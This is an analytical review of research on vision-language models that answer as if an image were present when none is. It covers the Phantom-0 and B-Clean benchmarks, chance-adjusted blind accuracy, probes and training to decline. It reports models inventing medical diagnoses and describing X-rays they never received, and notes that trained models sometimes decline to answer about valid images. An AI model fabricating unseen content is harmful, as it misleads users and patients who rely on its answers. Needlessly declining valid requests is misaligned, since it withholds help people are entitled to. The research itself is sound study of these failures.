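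None of these answers can be right, so Phantom-0 measures whether a model notices that an image is missing rather than how well it guesses. The wording of the questions also encourages the mistake, since asking for the number on a plate implies there is a plate to read. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products, but not when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

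The invented images tend to be alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five types of medical image, 200 times per type, without attaching any images. It reported diseases much more often than normal findings, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest an explanation. They assume that a model without an image answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

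P(answer | question, no image) = sum over images v of P(answer | question, v) × P(v | question)

Images tend to enter a collection because they show something noteworthy, so a model trained on the collection learns mostly from noteworthy images. This is visual priming in a new setting, since medical collections mostly contain scans of people who had a reason to be scanned. The idea that models average over these images is an assumption, but it fits the skew in the diagnoses.

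### How much accuracy remains without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks after removing the images or video frames, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues conclude that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the additional accuracy from having them.

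This ratio overstates what models know from the text, because it doesn't subtract what guessing earns. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% with the scans and tosses a coin without them would keep 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. A fairer ratio subtracts chance from both scores:

(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

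The table applies both ratios to three of the benchmarks, using the number of questions that Asadi and colleagues report each model answered without images. They describe MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) as having five options per question and MMMU-Pro as having four, so chance is 20% for the first two and 25% for MMMU-Pro. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

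| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
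| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Subtracting chance lowers every ratio, but a good deal remains, and all three models clearly beat guessing without the images. The model with the best scores with images, Gemini 3 Pro, also has the lowest ratios. On two of the tests its accuracy without images is smaller than its gain from them, which contradicts the claim about every model and benchmark. (The counts may come from different runs than the ones behind that claim.)

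The MMMU-Pro rows also show how quickly a filter can become outdated. The benchmark's builders had removed questions that text-only models could answer, yet these three models answered 45% to 50% of the remaining ones without images. They may know more than the models used for the filter, or may have seen the questions during training. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They take this as a sign that models have learned how these datasets are built, partly from leaked test questions.

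Asadi and colleagues argue that a benchmark score can't show whether the models ignore images when they have them. They don't claim that the models do.

### The wording of a blind test

The usual way to test a model without the image is to tell it that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two.

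They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made GPT-5.1 reason less or differently, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, telling a model to guess understates how much of a test is solvable from text. This method had been used to find and remove shortcuts from MicroVQA, which may be why so many remained.

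A blind VLM can also score below the language model it is built on. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 and its language model, Vicuna, the same text-only exam questions. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.8% correctly and Vicuna 53.9%. Training on images evidently made LLaVA-1.5 worse at handling text alone. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may have lost less of that ability.

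The same weakness can make an image seem more useful than it is. On questions from VQA v1, LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.29% with the photograph and 72.30% with a written description in its place. Kim and colleagues then had an image generator turn the description back into a picture, and the score rose to 84.36%. Since the new picture can't contain more facts about the original photograph than the description did, most of the 16 points lost were probably due to the absence of any image, not to missing information. To measure how much the text reveals about the answers, test builders should run a good language model as well as the VLM without its image.

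### Training on a test's own questions

A general-purpose model may still miss regularities peculiar to one test. To see how well a model could score by learning these regularities, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On the test's private questions, the model beat every frontier model and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had never received. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test.

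The result resembles the 2015 one, in which question-only networks beat people who had only the question. The small model had been trained on 100,000 ReXVQA questions, which the radiologists had not studied. The result shows that anyone who has learned the patterns in ReXVQA's questions and options can guess many answers from them. It doesn't show that frontier models fail to read X-rays, since the small model was not one of them.

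In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI methods, cites the chest X-ray result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". He argues that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The X-ray result can't support this, because it concerns a flaw in one test. The mirages on Phantom-0 are better evidence of a fault in the models themselves, but they show that the models fail to notice when an image is missing and don't measure how well the models interpret an image they have.

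Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmark builders should train on the test set to find such flaws before release. A builder trains a text-only model on some of the test questions and their answers, then has it answer the others. Repeating this with different parts held out gives a prediction for every question from a model that never trained on that question. If the predictions are often right, the builder can find the exploitable questions and remove or rewrite them.

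This kind of audit can detect a skew that exists only in the test, such as one option being correct too often, which general knowledge alone would not reveal. It needs enough questions for a model to learn from, so it will find less in a test with a few hundred items. It also measures a risk, because a regularity that a specially trained model can exploit may not affect the scores of models that never trained on the test.

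### B-Clean and its results

Asadi and colleagues' own remedy, B-Clean, tailors a benchmark to the models under comparison:

1. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images and without being told that they are missing.
2. The tester removes every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, the tester trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and also removes what that model can answer.
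4. The original models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Asadi and colleagues skipped the optional step. The table shows the results for three models, with accuracy in percent before and after filtering.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Share removed (%) | 77.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |
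| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues see as a sign that non-visual guessing had distorted the original order. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. This change is small, since the new order depends on about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. More notably, GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

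Yuan and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected the ranking of 27 models, with a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings before and after (1 means no change). But their models ranged from about 2 billion parameters to commercial flagships, and Joshi and colleagues point out that even a random selection of questions usually preserves the order of models that differ so much. Filtering may matter more for comparing models with similar scores, whose order can also depend on a few questions.

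### How much the filter removes by luck

B-Clean treats every correct blind answer as a sign that the question is compromised. But a model can also be lucky. If M models guess independently among N options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

For three models this is 49% with five options and 58% with four. B-Clean would thus discard about half of a benchmark even if the models guessed at random. A removal rate of about 75% is therefore much less alarming than it sounds, although these figures are not the share of removals due to luck, because the real models did better than random guessing.

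If the text gave away the answers to certain questions, the three models should tend to succeed on the same ones. Their separate blind scores on MicroVQA imply that the filter would have removed 79% of the questions if their successes were unrelated. It actually removed 77%, so one model's success on a question was only weakly related to the others'. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks. If they had been unrelated, the filter would have removed 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 85% of MMMU-Pro, about eight and ten points more than it did.

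Yuan and colleagues' filter is less affected by chance because it averages 40 answers per question. However, it keeps a question that only one of the five models can reliably answer from the text.

### Scores below chance

After filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA with the images, answering 37 of 240 questions correctly. Random guessing among five options would get about 48. The shortfall is 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the way the questions were selected would also be expected to lower the score. GPT-5.1 had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image, so it is wrong again whenever it gives the same answer with the image, and it would score zero if it always did so.

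The filter therefore keeps the questions for which the models' first guess is wrong. This makes B-Clean similar to VQA-CP, in which answers common in the training set are rare in the test set. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% doesn't measure what share of GPT-5.1's score came from guessing, because the filter also removed questions that were easy with the image.

Filtering also tends to leave faulty questions in, since a model that reasons correctly will seldom match a wrong official answer. When Joshi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the questions that all 27 of their models had missed, it rejected 420 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions as ambiguous, mislabelled or illegible. They had told it to reject a question when in doubt, so the true number is probably lower. The three models still scored 67% to 73% on the filtered MMMU-Pro, so most of the remaining questions must be sound. Their scores on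 the filtered MicroVQA, 15% to 23%, are too low to support the same conclusion.

### Filtering compared with pairing

The two remedies differ most clearly on yes/no questions. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, "yes" is correct for 80, and a blind model always answers "yes". B-Clean removes the 80 questions this model gets right, leaving 20 whose answer is "no". A program that always answers "no" then scores 100% without seeing an image. On complementary pairs, the same program would get half of the images right but none of the pairs.

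The effect is weaker when questions have more options. If a program can rule out the answer the filter's models gave, its chance of guessing correctly among five options rises from 20% to 25%, or higher if the models gave different wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues avoid the most severe form of the yes/no problem by removing only questions that models answer correctly more than 80% of the time.

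Filtering also doesn't guarantee that other models will need the images. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on a B-Clean benchmark are valid only for comparing the models used to filter it. A new model may answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone, so the tester has to filter again, which changes the test. On paired tests such as NaturalBench, no model can answer a question correctly for both images without seeing them.

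Filtering, however, needs no new images or annotators, and it works on any existing benchmark. It can also deal with questions that have no second image, like the one about the mosquito.

### Priors on questions that models can't answer blind

Priors can still affect a benchmark that passes a blind test. Singla and colleagues tested six open models without the images, and none answered more than 9.4% of any version of the questions correctly. The priors therefore rarely produce the right answer, but they may produce wrong answers when the model has the image, as they did when models kept answering "four" for the five-legged animals.

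It is unclear how often this happens on Singla and colleagues' questions, because weak vision, difficult reasoning and faulty questions could also explain the low scores with the images. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the AI-written answers for the hardest version, compared with 12% to 22% for the other versions. A more direct check would compare each wrong answer with the same model's answer without the image. If these match much more often than different models' wrong answers match each other, the prior probably contributed to the errors.

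Singla and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on their questions, rewarding correct and well-formatted answers. Its score on 200 questions from other sources rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. They interpret the gain as reduced reliance on the text. But the reward did not depend on how the model reached an answer, and only 40 of the 200 questions were designed to test priors, so better reasoning could explain the gain just as well.

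### Signals inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without the image, then examined the network's internal activity. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response to the image "mirage-like". If removing the image made it reply that it couldn't answer, they labelled its response to the image "non-mirage-like". They also paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed between versions. This gave them pairs of responses with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

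They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from a model's activity while it answered with the image present. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of probes on the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer, and of a comparison classifier that received only the words of the response.

| Model | Input to the classifier | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
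| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B | internal activity | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | words | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | internal activity | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | words | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The activity evidently contains some information about the label that the wording doesn't, although the advantage is small in some cases. Another type of probe, given the difference between the activity with and without the image, reached up to 97.4% on VQA-RAD. This high figure is partly to be expected, because the label depends on how similar the two responses are, and nearly identical responses will produce similar activity.

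Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may take the answer straight from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. To estimate how much the text helps, they measured how far the question raises the probability of the correct answer:

log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

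For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less likely. The model still gave mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, and probes detected them most easily there. Ben-Levi and colleagues think these responses came mainly from imagined images. If so, filtering out questions with revealing text would not change this behaviour. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two causes a hypothesis because they didn't test whether changing the model's internal activity changed its answers.

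### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the behaviour instead of the benchmark. They first show why ordinary training permits it. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss that exceeds that of the best model overall by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I)

Complementary pairs are meant to increase this same quantity, the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. When it is small, training does little to make a model use the image. Training data also rarely contain missing or mismatched images, so a model has few examples from which to learn how to handle them.

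Their method therefore shows the model each training question with four inputs: the correct image, a blank image, a different image of the same type (such as another patient's X-ray), and an image from an unrelated field. The model should answer when given the correct image and decline otherwise. The question stays the same, as with complementary pairs, so the model can't work out the right response from the text alone. A program can pick the extra images, so they don't need the annotation that complementary pairs require.

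Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten VLMs. The models gave mirage answers to 45–88% of the blank or wrong images before the training and 3–18% after it. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the right type. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer about a correct image. One model, trained four times with different random settings, did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases.

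The training also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, which the models had not trained on, from 38.0% to 5.2%. The models had learned to detect when they lacked the right image, but their accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of its earlier level.
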